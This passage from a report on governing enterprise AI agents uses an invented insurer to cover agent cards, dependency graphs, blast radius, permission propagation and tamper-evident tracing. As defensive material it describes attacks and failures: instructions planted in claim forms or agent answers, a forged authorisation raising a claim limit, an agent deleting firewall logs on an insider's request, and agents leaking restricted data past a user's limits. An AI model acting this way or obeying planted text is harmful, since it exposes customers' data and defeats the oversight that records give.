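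| If it fails | Switch it off in the platform's console and sort the mailbox by hand. Last good version: 1.3.2 | Owner |

The entry on least privilege, which records a failure, is probably the most useful line on the card. If the form had only a box marked "compliant", the supervisor might have ticked it in good faith, since the agent does nothing that she couldn't do herself.

The test results give counts because a single percentage would hide the errors on injury claims and how few of those claims were tested. The agent sorted 97% of all claims correctly but sent 2 of the 40 injury claims (5%) to the fast queue. With so small a sample, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 17%. A reviewer who sees the counts can ask for a larger test before renewing the agent's approval.

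A low-tier agent needs only its inventory entry, perhaps with a list of connections that the platform fills in.

### What a buyer cannot find out

Some entries need information that only the vendor has. The best evidence on how much vendors publish is *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, in which Staufer and colleagues tried to fill in 45 fields for each of 30 products, using information that was public on 31 December 2025.

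The researchers chose the 30 products from 95 candidates. Each product had to be publicly available, usable without software engineering skills and suited to a wide range of tasks. It also had to attract a lot of interest or come from a large or prominent developer. Seven of them filled in the fields, dividing the work by field rather than by product, which made the entries more consistent. At least one other person checked every entry, and they settled 37 disagreements among the 1,350 fields by discussion. They also used a language model to look for mistakes. The companies had four weeks to send corrections, but only four made substantive comments. The researchers did not run the agents to check whether the documentation was accurate.

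They found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields, or 17%. The gaps were concentrated in safety:

| Type of product | Products | Safety fields | No public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | 96 | 42 (44%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 40 | 24 (60%) |
| Enterprise platforms | 13 | 104 | 69 (66%) |
| All | 30 | 240 | 135 (56%) |

Each product had eight safety fields, and enterprise platforms had public information for fewer than three of them on average. An empty field for known incidents may be good news, but gaps in the other seven are harder to interpret favorably. Of the 30 products, 25 had no public internal safety results and 23 had no information about testing by outsiders.

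Only four of the 30 agents had their own system card covering the agent as well as its model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. That count may be too high. Elsewhere in the same paper, Staufer and colleagues say that only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use have one, and their entry for Claude Code refers readers to the system card for Opus 4.5, which is a model. None of the four is a platform for building enterprise agents.

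Makers of enterprise platforms tend to treat safety as compliance and data security. HubSpot's Breeze has several compliance certificates, and an outside firm has tested how easily an intruder could break into it, but HubSpot published neither the method nor the results. For seven of the 13 enterprise products, the makers offer safeguards that customers can set up but don't document any isolation of the agent from other systems. In effect, customers are responsible for making the agent safe but have little information about how the platform behaves.

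A company that builds on such a platform may not be able to state on its card how often the platform's defences stop a planted instruction, whether a compromised agent could reach other systems on the platform, or what outside testers found. The vendor couldn't supply everything even if it wanted to, because it has never seen the triage agent's instructions or the insurer's claims system and so can't know how the combination behaves. Staufer and colleagues describe such an agent as a joint product of the platform and the business customer, neither of which can fully see what the other contributed.

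The Index counts only public information, and vendors may show customers more under a confidentiality agreement. Some will also have published more since December 2025. The insurer should therefore ask the vendor for whatever is missing and record the answer with a date. It can also borrow a convention from the Index, which uses "None found" where the researchers found nothing and "None" where they confirmed that a feature did not exist. An entry such as "Vendor has published no tests" warns the next reader, who might mistake an empty box for an oversight. The insurer has to run its own tests for anything the vendor doesn't supply, as it did with the 300 old claims.

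### Cards written by hand and cards generated from the platform

The insurer has 720 agents in its high and medium tiers. At 45 minutes a card, writing all of them by hand would take 540 hours. Keeping them accurate would be harder. If 5% of the agents changed each month without anyone recording it, the chance of a card still being accurate after a year would be 0.95¹², or about 54%. Roughly 330 cards would then contain at least one error. The 5% is a guess, and it may be too low because low-code tools make agents so easy to change.

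Elsayed and Jones recommend that governance software generate the cards by reading configuration and permissions directly from the platforms. This makes sense for anything the platforms already store, such as the connected tools, the sign-in accounts and the date of the last change. They also want the software to test agents continually and post the results on the card. Repeated tests could reveal a change that doesn't appear in the configuration, such as the vendor switching to a newer model, but they would still miss new kinds of claim that are not among the test cases.

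DOE takes a similar approach with its cards for datasets, models, agents and tools. Its *Contribute to a FAIR, Machine-Actionable Web of Science* advises teams to capture information automatically where possible, start a dataset's card when they create the dataset, and then treat the card as a "living file". DOE also supplies instructions that an AI coding agent can use to inspect a dataset and its documentation and fill in most of the card. These instructions are for datasets, where many of the facts are in the files themselves.

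An agent's purpose and the person accountable for it can't be read as directly from its files. The platform records who built the triage agent, but not who is accountable for it now. A language model could draft a well-written purpose from the agent's instructions, but if the supervisor had mistakenly told the agent to send injury claims to the fast queue, the draft would present that as the agent's purpose. A purpose on the card is useful because somebody wrote it separately from the instructions, so people can notice when the two disagree.

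Generated cards can also hide unauthorised changes. Suppose a colleague connects the triage agent to the payment system. A handwritten card would still omit the payment system a year later. A generated card would list it by the next day among the approved tools. The card would be accurate, but readers could not tell that nobody had approved the access.

The insurer can avoid this by keeping the approved version of the card and comparing the live configuration with it every night. The card can then show any new connection as "not yet approved" until a reviewer has looked at it. Mavračić's Policy Cards use a similar arrangement. Each card has a version number and a checksum (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file), and every change needs new approval.

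The right-hand column of the triage agent's card shows the practical way to divide the work. The platform supplies the configuration, the owner writes the purpose and expected behaviour, and a reviewer judges the risk and the access. If the owner and reviewer together spend 20 minutes on each agent, the 720 cards take 240 hours, most of it spent on questions that software can't settle.

### Whether a card describes what the agent does

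Some fields on an agent card record only what people intended, and the agent may act differently because its actions depend on what its model produces. The entry "Does not pay claims" records what the supervisor intended when she wrote the instructions, but a sentence planted in a claim form could still lead the model to attempt a payment.

The permissions on a card set limits that don't depend on the model. If the agent's account has no access to the payment system and no other agent will pay on its behalf, any attempt to make a payment fails, whatever the model's goal. The test results record what the agent did, but only on old claims and with an earlier version of its instructions.

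Even the intentions are useful, because an investigator can compare the agent's behaviour with them. A log entry showing that the triage agent opened a medical file looks like authorised access without the card, but it is evidence of a fault if the card lists only the form and the policy as necessary for sorting claims.

A more serious worry is that a card can make people less careful. A reviewer who reads "does not pay claims" may not check whether the agent could, and a card's wording is a poor guide to what an agent can do. Two annotators read the 310 public A2A cards that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues had collected and judged 282 of them benign, but they assessed only the text, and a dishonest provider can write an ordinary description. Staufer and colleagues warn of a related false assurance, in which buyers and regulators rely on documents about the model when the risk comes from the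 agent's tools and setting.

It helps to record the basis for each important statement, so readers can see that "does not pay claims (owner's statement)" is much weaker than "cannot pay claims (account refused by the payment system, tested 2 December)". Whether cards prevent incidents is unknown. Elsayed and Jones call their card a preliminary prototype and did not test it, and developers often leave model cards, the closest precedent, incomplete. It therefore makes sense to start with the 120 agents in the high tier and see whether anyone uses the cards.

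A card also covers only one agent. The triage agent's card lists the fraud-checking agent among its connections, but not the systems that the fraud-checking agent can access.

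## Mapping what each agent can reach

A reviewer could trace what the triage agent can obtain through the fraud-checking agent by opening the fraud-checking agent's card, then the card of every agent it calls, and so on. A dependency graph saves this work by combining the connections on all the cards into one map. One practitioner interviewed by Elsayed and Jones wanted to see an application's direct abilities and then "what is second degree, third degree".

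### Building the graph

Each node in the graph is an agent, a tool, a data store or a credential, meaning an account or key that an agent signs in with. Each link records that one node can call, read, write to or sign in with another. Credentials need their own nodes because two agents that share a key can both reach everything it opens.

The links come from three sources:

- Configuration shows which tools and agents a builder connected. Platforms can usually export it.
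- Granted permissions show what each account can open, whether or not the agent has a tool for it. *CreepScope* (2026), a study of access that agents keep after they have used it, lists where to look: active tokens (temporary passes), the access policy in force, delegated credentials and cached sessions. An agent may still hold a token for a system after an administrator has changed the policy.
- Observed calls, taken from records of past runs, show which links agents have used. They miss a link that an agent uses once a year, or one that only an attacker would use.

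These sources will sometimes disagree, so each link needs a label with its source. For example, an agent may be connected to a tool that its account can't use, which is harmless until somebody widens the account's access. The agent may also have a permission with no matching tool, which may be useless to the agent but valuable to an intruder who steals the agent's key.

Permissions also overstate what an agent is meant to do. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) points out that organisations reassign work hourly but change access rights slowly, so an agent can nearly always do more than its assignment. The purpose on the agent's card shows which of the possible actions in the graph it should take.

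For agents written in code, software can extract much of the graph. *AgentFlow* draws separate links for an agent's parts, the order in which control can pass between agents and tools, and the movement of data. It searched 5,399 programs for paths by which text in a prompt could influence a powerful tool, such as one that sends email, and flagged 238 programs. A manual check of 100 of its reports confirmed 73. In 25 of the other 27, the path was real but the tool was fairly harmless, such as a read-only database query. It also missed 9 risks among 100 unflagged agents. The method therefore traces paths well but is less good at distinguishing dangerous paths from harmless ones. It does not cover low-code agents, for which a company has to rely on platform exports.

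### The triage agent and the medical files

Suppose the invented insurer gives the triage agent its own account, which can't open medical files. The agent's card now looks safe. The relevant part of the graph has eight nodes: three agents, four data stores and the fraud team's account.

| From | Link | To |
|---|---|---|
| Triage agent | can read | Shared mailbox |
| Triage agent | can read | Policy database |
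| Triage agent | can read and write | Claims system |
| Triage agent | can call | Fraud-checking agent |
| Fraud-checking agent | signs in with | Fraud team's account |
| Fraud team's account | can read | Claims system |
| Fraud team's account | can read | Medical files |
| Payment agent | can read | Claims system |

An agent's effective reach is everything it can get to along permitted links, directly or through other nodes. Computing it means starting with the agent's own links, adding whatever those nodes link to, and repeating until nothing new appears. The triage agent's own links lead to four nodes. The second round adds the fraud team's account, and the third adds the medical files. If the triage agent asks why a claim looks suspicious, the fraud-checking agent may quote the claimant's medical history in its answer.

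The insurer could remove the link between the two agents, or make the fraud-checking agent respect the rights of whoever is asking:

| Arrangement | Triage agent's effective reach | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| As built | Mailbox, policy database, claims system, fraud-checking agent, fraud team's account, medical files | 6 |
| Link between the agents removed | Mailbox, policy database, claims system | 3 |
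| Fraud-checking agent checks the requester's rights | Mailbox, policy database, claims system, fraud-checking agent | 4 |

Removing the link also removes the fraud check. With a rights check, the fraud-checking agent can use only the access that it and the requester both have:

{claims system, medical files} ∩ {mailbox, policy database, claims system} = {claims system}

*Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that applies a similar rule to every task one agent hands to another, so access can only shrink along a chain of agents.

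The requester should be the original user where there is one. If a claims handler without medical access asks a question through the triage agent, the answer should be limited to what the handler is allowed to see. When an incoming form starts the run, no employee is signed in, so the fraud-checking agent has to check the permissions of the triage agent's own account.

The check may be too strict if detecting fraud in injury claims requires medical files. The fraud-checking agent could then keep its access but return only "suspicious" or "not suspicious". This would reveal far less than a written answer, though the verdict would still depend partly on the medical file.

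*EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) tested a very similar arrangement in simulated companies. An assistant passed a user's questions to a specialist agent with access to restricted records, some of which the user was not entitled to see. Across ten models, restricted information reached the user in 70 of 90 runs. The specialist could have asked what the user was allowed to see but never did, and the assistant passed on 70 of the specialist's 73 disclosures. In the personnel scenario, the agents never revealed anyone's pay but gave out restricted performance ratings in 21 of 30 runs.

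When the researchers changed the workflow to pass the requester's permissions to the specialist, none of 20 new runs leaked restricted information, and the requester still got an answer every time. The retest used only one model, and 20 clean runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%, but it is the best available evidence for the repair in the table's last row.

Software outside the model should make the check. Zhao and Lin (2026), in *DEPUTYBENCH*, gave agents 100 pairs of office tasks in which the same request was allowed in one version and forbidden in the other. The best of 11 model configurations handled both versions correctly in 59.8% of pairs. In the forbidden versions, 78.3% of violations came from opening a protected record too early, often before finding out whether the request was allowed. On a separate set of 12 tasks with protected records, telling the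 agents which checks to make raised success sharply, to between 97% and 100%. But somebody has to know the right checks in advance, and the insurer can then build them into the records system.

### Which way the damage travels

A map of calls between agents alone gives a poor picture of where errors go. Zhan and colleagues write that authority flows down from the agent that assigns a task, while the influence of data spreads across the system. For example, the triage agent calls the fraud-checking agent, which sends its answer back. If the fraud-checking agent wrongly clears a claim, the triage agent puts it in the fast queue, the claims system stores that choice, and the payment agent acts on it.

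Blast radius has to include both kinds of movement. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust between agents, describes methods that count only the resources a node can access. On that definition the payment agent is outside the triage agent's blast radius, even though the triage agent can write false entries that the payment agent will read. Counting both gives these results for the graph as built:

| Agent | Effective reach | Nodes its errors can affect | Blast radius if taken over |
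|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| Fraud-checking | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Payment | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The fraud-checking agent's blast radius is much larger than its reach because its answers can influence what the triage agent does. An attacker could hide an instruction in one of those answers to get the triage agent to include policy records in its next question. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models this with a second network, on top of the technical one, that records who can put content in front of whom.

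The rights check reduces the triage agent's blast radius from seven nodes to five but leaves the fraud-checking agent's at seven. The insurer could shrink the second by limiting the answers to a fixed format and giving the fraud-checking agent a narrower account. The counts don't measure severity. The payment agent has the lowest count, but its mistakes cost the insurer money directly.

### Whose rights the agent uses

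An agent can act with its user's rights, its builder's rights or its own, and the choice changes the shape of the graph.

An agent that runs with the user's rights has no fixed links to data, because what it can reach depends on who is using it. An agent with 300 users therefore has up to 300 maps, but it gives no user access to anything new. The user must sign in for this to work, and not every channel supports that. According to Microsoft, Copilot Studio supports user sign-in for tools in Teams and on custom websites but not in mobile apps.

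An agent that runs with its builder's rights links to the builder's account and every system that account can reach. When the triage agent signed in as the supervisor, it could reach nine systems. If she is promoted and gains access to a tenth, so does the agent, even though nobody has changed it. All of her agents link to the same account.

An agent with its own identity has a short, stable list of links, and its actions are traceable. But anyone who can call it may benefit from its access, which is the fault in the worked example. The most defensible arrangement is to give each agent its own identity and have it carry the requester's rights with each task. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly advises that when one agent delegates to another, the permission should expire and the chain of grants should be recorded.

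Rights are hard to pass securely along a chain of agents. Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, simulated a health insurance claim that passed from a patient's agent to a hospital's and then to an insurer's. Every agent signed its own requests, and a separate document recorded what the patient's side had authorised. The system rejected 14 of 15 attacks. In the remaining attack, the researchers added the right to approve reimbursements to the rights the hospital's agent had received, and the path check accepted the change because it looked only at which agents were in the chain. In a further test, the hospital's agent used a key it legitimately shared to raise the limit on a claim from €120 to €9,000, and the forged authorisation was accepted. A sound design therefore needs to compare the rights at every step and prevent intermediaries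 from rewriting the original grant.

Few companies will have their agents confined by default. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), which also describes a vendor's product, found no built-in confinement in three of four widely used agent frameworks and only partial confinement in the fourth. Stricter controls can stop legitimate work. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) tested a system that narrows agents' rights at each step and blocks dangerous combinations of actions. It lowered the agents' usefulness by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another.

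Standards are still some way off. NIST published a concept paper on agent identity in February that drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NCCoE), still invites comments.

### Bills of materials for agents

A bill of materials lists what an agent is made of. Companies already use software bills of materials, which list a program's components, with their dependencies and licences. AI versions add models and datasets. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) notes that AI bills of materials are machine-readable, unlike model cards.

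An agent's inventory needs further entries because the agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions and connected services. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes adding the prompts, the initial contents of memory and the MCP servers. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) specifies a record for each reusable package of agent abilities, listing its version, permissions, dependencies, known vulnerabilities and checksum. The record uses an existing software format, so ordinary vulnerability scanners can read it.

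If researchers find a flaw in a component that reads PDFs, the hypothetical insurer can search its bills of materials for every agent that contains the component, then use the graph to see what those agents can reach. A list that leaves out the connections between components supports only the search. In a comparison on 100 agent programs, one existing tool produced 3,615 entries but identified no agents or connections. *AgentFlow* listed 2,295 components and 1,008 connections.

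Agent bills of materials are not yet standardized, and customers can't complete one alone. A company that uses a closed model can't compute a checksum to see whether the model has changed, so it has to rely on a statement from the provider. On a low-code platform, only the vendor can list the underlying software.

### What the graph leaves out

Some agents choose their tools or partners while they run. If the triage agent may pick any agent from a directory, its effective reach includes everything those agents can reach, and it grows whenever somebody adds an entry. The insurer can restrict the choice to an approved list, which makes the graph finite again but gives up some flexibility. It can also build the graph during the run. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Wu, 2026) describes SEAGENT, which tracks how information flows between agents and tools and blocks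 calls that break a policy.

Another company's agent appears on the map as a single node, and the insurer can't see what it connects to, even if it has an A2A card. The insurer should mark such a node as "unknown beyond this point" and assume that anything sent there may be passed on. A contract can require the other firm to name its subcontractors, though the insurer can't easily verify the answer.

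A link also doesn't show what passes along it, so a harmful call would look the same on a graph as a harmless one. In one run of *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether a user's limits still hold when agents hand over work, a user asked for an audit of support tickets and wanted to review the findings before anything left the company. A supervising agent omitted that limit when it assigned work to two others, and both sent the record outside the company.

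An access check shown on the map may not be working. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a shared workspace that reported success even when it had failed to apply the user's access limits, so people kept working without limits they believed were in place. The insurer should test important checks by making requests that they should block.

The largest practical problem is density. Suppose each of the insurer's 2,400 agents can pass content to an average of two others, chosen at random. In a large random network, the share of agents that a widespread takeover could eventually reach, s, satisfies

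s = 1 − e^(−2s)

which gives s ≈ 0.80, or about 1,900 agents. Real connections cluster by department, so the true figure would probably be lower. But a graph in which most agents can reach most others gives reviewers little help in choosing where to start.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) scores the links between agents and hides those below a threshold to reduce clutter. An agent that writes to a store is linked to any agent that reads it, and agents that can communicate with each other are linked in both directions. A link's basic score is ½ if the resources involved share only the company, ⅛ if they share a division and 1/32 if they share a team. Sensitive data can at most double the score, so a link across divisions always outranks one within a division. Parisel illustrates the method with an invented company and treats a path as a reason to investigate, not as proof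 that data flows along it.

Querying the graph is simpler than drawing all of it. The insurer could list every agent that reads mail from outsiders and can also reach medical files, then show only the paths from the mail to the files. In the worked example, that query returns the triage agent, and the link to fix is the call to the fraud-checking agent.

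## Recording what agents do

The hypothetical insurer needs a record of its agents' runs to find out whether they have ever used the route from the triage agent to the medical files, and for which claim.

### Logs and traces

The simplest record is a log of inputs and outputs. For a burst pipe claim, the log might show only that a claim form arrived at 09:14:02 and that the claim went to the fraud team at 09:14:31. A decision trace also records each step in the 29 seconds between them. Elsayed and Jones call traces a "gold-mine" for debugging and say that governance experts often consider them more important than logs.

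A trace may include the model's reasoning text, which may not accurately explain why the agent acted. The software that runs the tools writes the records of tool calls, so those records don't depend on the reasoning text.

Ordinary logs are still useful as a check on the trace. The medical records system keeps its own log, independent of the agent platform. If that log shows 40 opened files and the traces account for only one, the traces are incomplete. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends this kind of comparison and warns that tools can act outside the scope of an agent's monitoring.

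### How a trace is built

1. When a run starts, the agent's software creates a trace identifier, which every record of that run will carry.
2. The software opens a record for the run as a whole, with its own identifier and a start time. Programmers call such a record a span.
3. Each model call, tool call or handoff gets a further record, which names the record it belongs to. These links turn a flat list into a nested one.
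4. When the agent calls another agent, it sends along the trace identifier and the identifier of the calling step. The second agent's software continues the same trace instead of starting a new one.

The trace below records the burst pipe claim. The fictional insurer has given the triage agent its own account but does not yet require the fraud-checking agent to check the requester's rights.

| Step | Part of | Record | Account | Result |
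|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | `invoke_agent` Claims triage | | Run starts when the form arrives |
| 2 | 1 | `chat` | | Model asks for the policy |
| 3 | 1 | `execute_tool` read_policy | Triage agent's | Policy was in force |
| 4 | 1 | `chat` | | Model asks for a fraud check |
| 5 | 1 | `invoke_agent` Fraud check | | Second agent receives the claim |
| 6 | 5 | `chat` | | Model asks for past claims and the medical file |
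| 7 | 5 | `execute_tool` read_claims | Fraud team's | Two earlier claims |
| 8 | 5 | `execute_tool` read_medical_file | Fraud team's | The customer's medical file |
| 9 | 5 | `chat` | | Model answers "suspicious" |
| 10 | 1 | `chat` | | Model chooses the fraud team's queue |
| 11 | 1 | `execute_tool` set_queue | Triage agent's | Claim changes queue |

The burst pipe hurt nobody, so the agents had no obvious reason to open a medical file at step 8. The two-line log would not show that they had opened it, and neither would the triage agent's own records, which end at the handoff. An investigator can connect the file to the claim because both agents recorded their steps under the same trace identifier.

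### The OpenTelemetry conventions

The names `invoke_agent`, `chat` and `execute_tool` come from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring software. Its conventions for generative AI set the name of each record and field, so that one viewer can display traces of agents from different makers. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes fields for the agent's identifier and version, the conversation, the model that the agent requested and the model that answered. The last two can differ, so recording both helps an investigator notice that a vendor has switched to a newer model.

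The conventions are unfinished. The project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) found no official release there by 21 August. On 4 December, *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) reported that everything in the repository was still marked "Development", so field names can still change.

Some field names in OpenTelemetry's conventions have already changed. Greptime (2026), which sells a database for monitoring data, lists changes in five successive versions, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider. OpenTelemetry tells makers of older software to keep using the old names unless a customer opts in to the new ones. Two agents can therefore follow the conventions and still use different names, so a search for the new name will miss the agent that uses the old one.

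Agents on different platforms may not follow the conventions at all, which causes three problems. The most serious is a broken trace. If the fraud-checking agent's platform ignores the incoming identifier, steps 6 to 9 become a separate trace, and somebody has to match the two halves by time and claim number. For example, Drupal's *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)*, a proposal to improve the website software's AI monitoring, mentions a trail that a contributor had to reconstruct by hand because the linking details were not in a standard field.

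Platforms can also use different names for the same fact, or the same name for different facts. Holloran gives the example of input tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. OpenAI's count includes tokens cached from earlier calls, but Anthropic's main count excludes them. For a call with 10,000 input tokens, 9,000 of them read from the cache, OpenAI would report 10,000 and Anthropic 1,000. A company that copied both counts into one cost chart would greatly underestimate the cost of the Anthropic call.

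A company can fix differences in names and counts centrally. Honeycomb's *OpenTelemetry Collector Configuration for LLM Observability* (2026) describes a relay that receives records from every agent, converts the fields to one scheme and removes sensitive text before passing them on. Honeycomb sells the monitoring service that receives the records, but the relay is vendor-neutral. The relay can't restore an identifier that one agent never sent to another.

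Passing identifiers is getting easier. Under a finalised Model Context Protocol (MCP) proposal, an agent puts them in a field called `_meta` when it calls a tool. According to the documentation for Strands Agents, a set of agent-building tools, version 2 of the official MCP library does this automatically, while version 1 needs patches on the receiving side (*strands.tools.mcp.mcp_instrumentation*). Connecting a new agent framework to the conventions is still a lot of work. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes an attempt to have AI agents do much of it, with engineers reviewing the result.

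### The context of each step

The trace shows that the fraud-checking agent opened a medical file but not whether it was allowed to. To determine that, an investigator needs to know the circumstances of the step. Elsayed and Jones's interviewees asked for details of the user, how the agent signed in and which permissions were active at the time. The versions of the model, instructions and tools matter too.

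| Context | Field in the AI conventions | Value at step 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and version | Yes | Fraud-checking agent, 2.1.0 |
| Model | Yes | The vendor's November version |
| Instructions | Optional, as full text | Version saved with agent 2.1.0 |
| Tool | Name, and optionally its definition | `read_medical_file`, version 3 |
| Requesting user | No | No person; the triage agent asked |
| Account used | No | Fraud team's account |
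| Permissions active | No | Read the claims system and medical files |
| Policy check or approval | No | None |

The last four rows matter most for accountability, and the conventions don't cover them. TinyFish, a software vendor, argues that the conventions suit a developer looking for a bug. They identify the software that ran but have no field for who authorised it, whether a policy allowed a tool call or whether a person approved the call. The invented insurer can add its own fields, but it has to get every platform to fill them in the same way.

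Each record should include the permissions the agent had at the time, because permissions change. If the insurer later removes the fraud-checking agent's access to medical files, an investigator who looks up its current permissions would conclude that step 8 was impossible. Definitions of actions can also change. In the control system that Oswal and Cadeddu built, customers define the actions their agents may take and can revise those definitions, so each record points to the version in force at the time.

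The details in each record should come from the sign-in system and the software around the agent. If an agent can fill in the "requesting user" field itself, a planted instruction could make it enter a false name. Even an accurate record is weak evidence of who acted if the agent used an employee's account.

### How much to keep

Suppose the insurer's 2,400 agents each run 50 times a day, with 20 steps a run and 5 kilobytes a step:

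2,400 × 50 × 20 × 5 KB = 12,000,000 KB = 12 GB a day

That is about 4.4 terabytes a year, which would fit on a single large disk. But the figure of 5 kilobytes a step is right only if each record holds only new text. A model has no memory between calls, so the software usually sends it the run's whole history with each call. If every other step is a model call and each call's record includes the history, a run takes up 550 kilobytes instead of 100, and the daily total rises to 66 GB. This is one reason the Australian Signals Directorate describes agent logs as repetitive and recommends storage-efficient methods. The insurer can store each piece of text once and refer to it by an identifier.

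The average also hides agents that get stuck. An agent that repeats a failed step once a second for a day writes 86,400 records, about as many as 86 normal agents write in that time. Oswal and Cadeddu found that agents retry most when they are refused. So when an agent attempts an action nobody has defined, their system updates one row for that type of action instead of adding a row for each attempt.

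Sampling, which means keeping only some of the traces, reduces the volume further. It works well for detecting common problems but badly for investigating individual complaints. If the insurer keeps a random 1% of runs and the triage agent misroutes five injury claims a day, the chance of keeping at least one of them is about 5% on a given day and 78% over a month. But when one of the injured customers complains, there is a 99% chance that the trace no longer exists.

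Chains of agents make this worse if each agent samples independently. If two agents each keep 1% of their runs, a complete trace of a run involving both survives once in 10,000 times. The agents should therefore share one decision about whether to keep the whole trace. At the start of a run, nobody can know whether it will matter. If the insurer waits until the run ends, it can keep every trace that contains an error, a refused request or a sensitive file, but it must first store all traces for a short time.

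A simpler rule is to decide how many traces to keep by risk tier. If the 120 high-tier agents are as busy as the rest, their complete traces take up 0.6 GB a day, or 5% of the total, so the insurer has little reason to keep only a sample of them. It can keep a small share of the traces from meeting summarisers and document finders.

EU rules will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months. Beyond any legal minimum, the insurer has to weigh the need to answer late complaints against the risk of holding personal data. It could keep the list of steps for two years and the text for 90 days, except where a complaint or investigation is open. After a year, it could still show that an agent had opened a customer's medical file, but not what the agent had written about it.

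### Personal data and access to traces

A full trace of step 8 contains the customer's medical file. If the insurer lets all its developers read traces, they can see medical records without having access to the records system. This is the same fault as an agent that lets people use its builder's access, except that the data leaks through the monitoring. Holloran adds that a company's tracing vendor probably has looser access controls than the company's own database.

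For this reason, the OpenTelemetry conventions leave out prompts, answers and the details of tool calls unless somebody turns them on. But by default, step 8 would show only that the agent used `read_medical_file`, not whose file it opened. A sensible compromise is to record the claim number and file number as separate fields and put the text in a more restricted store. The conventions let a record link to text stored elsewhere.

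Removing personal data automatically is less reliable, because a filter can recognise a policy number but may miss the health information in a sentence such as "my back hasn't been right since the ceiling came down".

Most people who use traces don't need the text in them. An agent's owner mainly needs to see which steps ran and which failed, and security staff need the same for every agent. Anyone who reads the text should already have the right to see the underlying data, and the insurer should record who opened which trace. Traces also show what employees asked their agents to do and when, so the privacy rules on monitoring staff apply.

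Agents should not be able to change the records. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's hypothetical examples, an insider asks an agent that installs security patches to "clean up the firewall logs" as well, and it deletes them because its permissions allow it. The guidance advises giving agents no write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete them.

### Tamper-evident records

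Administrators can still alter a record, so some systems make alterations detectable. Each entry gets a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the entry's contents and the previous entry's fingerprint:

fingerprint of entry *n* = H(entry *n*, fingerprint of entry *n* − 1)

Nobody can feasibly find two different inputs for which H gives the same result. If somebody changes "medical file" to "policy" in step 8, that step's fingerprint changes and no longer matches the one used to compute step 9's fingerprint, so anyone who recomputes the chain will notice.

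The chain alone stops only careless tampering, because an administrator who can change one entry can also recompute all later fingerprints. Oswal and Cadeddu's system digitally signs each entry with a key that never leaves a separate key-management service. Customers can export the records and check them with an independent tool. An operator who controls both the database and the signing service could still rewrite the history and sign it again, but anyone with an earlier export could show that the two versions differ.

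The insurer could get much of this protection simply by sending the last fingerprint of each day to its outside auditor. That fingerprint depends on all 2.4 million steps recorded that day, so changing any of them later would produce a different fingerprint.

A valid chain does not prove that its entries are true or that the record is complete. If the triage agent used the supervisor's account, the chain will preserve a false record that she opened the file. A step that the platform never recorded leaves no gap, and somebody can cut off the newest entries and leave a shorter chain that is still valid. Oswal and Cadeddu admit that they got this wrong at first. Their software now marks an export as incomplete if it cannot determine whether the export is complete.

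Signing also takes time. Each entry depends on the one before, so if every action has to wait for its signature, actions queue up when agents are busy. Signing the entry shortly after the action avoids this delay, but somebody could alter the entry before it is signed without leaving evidence.

The checking can also fail. One of Oswal and Cadeddu's own verifiers showed a ready status for fifty days while checking nothing. The insurer can guard against this by regularly altering an entry in a test copy and confirming that the alarm goes off. Oswal and Cadeddu sell agent software and have run this system only in a few private pilots, without measuring outcomes, so their paper is better evidence of how such records fail than of how well they work. Their chain covers decisions about whether to allow an action, not every step of a trace.

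Permanent records can conflict with a duty to delete personal data. The usual solution is to store the text and a random value outside the chain, and put only a fingerprint of the two combined inside it. The random value prevents anyone from identifying a short text by testing likely ones against the fingerprint. The insurer can then delete the text and the random value without breaking the chain.

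### What platforms offer

There is little evidence on how much tracing platforms offer, and most of it concerns tools for programmers. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, from May 2026, describes three coding assistants. VS Code Copilot exported full traces, OpenAI Codex exported log events and usage measurements, and Claude Code exported log events and usage measurements, with traces in beta. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic added trace export to its platform for building agents, as a public beta. Coverage is improving, but a product that "supports OpenTelemetry" may export much less than a trace.

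Less evidence is available about the low-code platforms where most of the insurer's agents run. Elsayed and Jones write that few monitoring tools show how agents make decisions when they communicate with one another, but they don't name or count the tools. The AI Agent Index relied on public documents, so it can't show what a customer's traces would contain.

The insurer can test this before it commits to a platform. It can run a made-up burst pipe claim through two linked agents, export the trace, and ask someone who built neither agent to work out from it which files the agents opened and whose account they used. If the trace doesn't show this, the insurer can route its agents' tool calls through its own relay, which records each call and the account behind it. The relay wouldn't record the model's text or anything an agent did without calling a tool through it, but it would have recorded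 step 8.

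## Explaining why an agent acted as it did

A good trace shows that an agent refused a claim and whose account it used. People who ask why it refused usually want to know more, and what they want to know depends on what they have to do next.

Suppose the invented insurer wrongly refuses a claim for a storm-damaged roof. The policy began on 4 March and the storm came on 5 March, but the customer's handwritten 5 looks like a 3. Five linked agents handled the claim:

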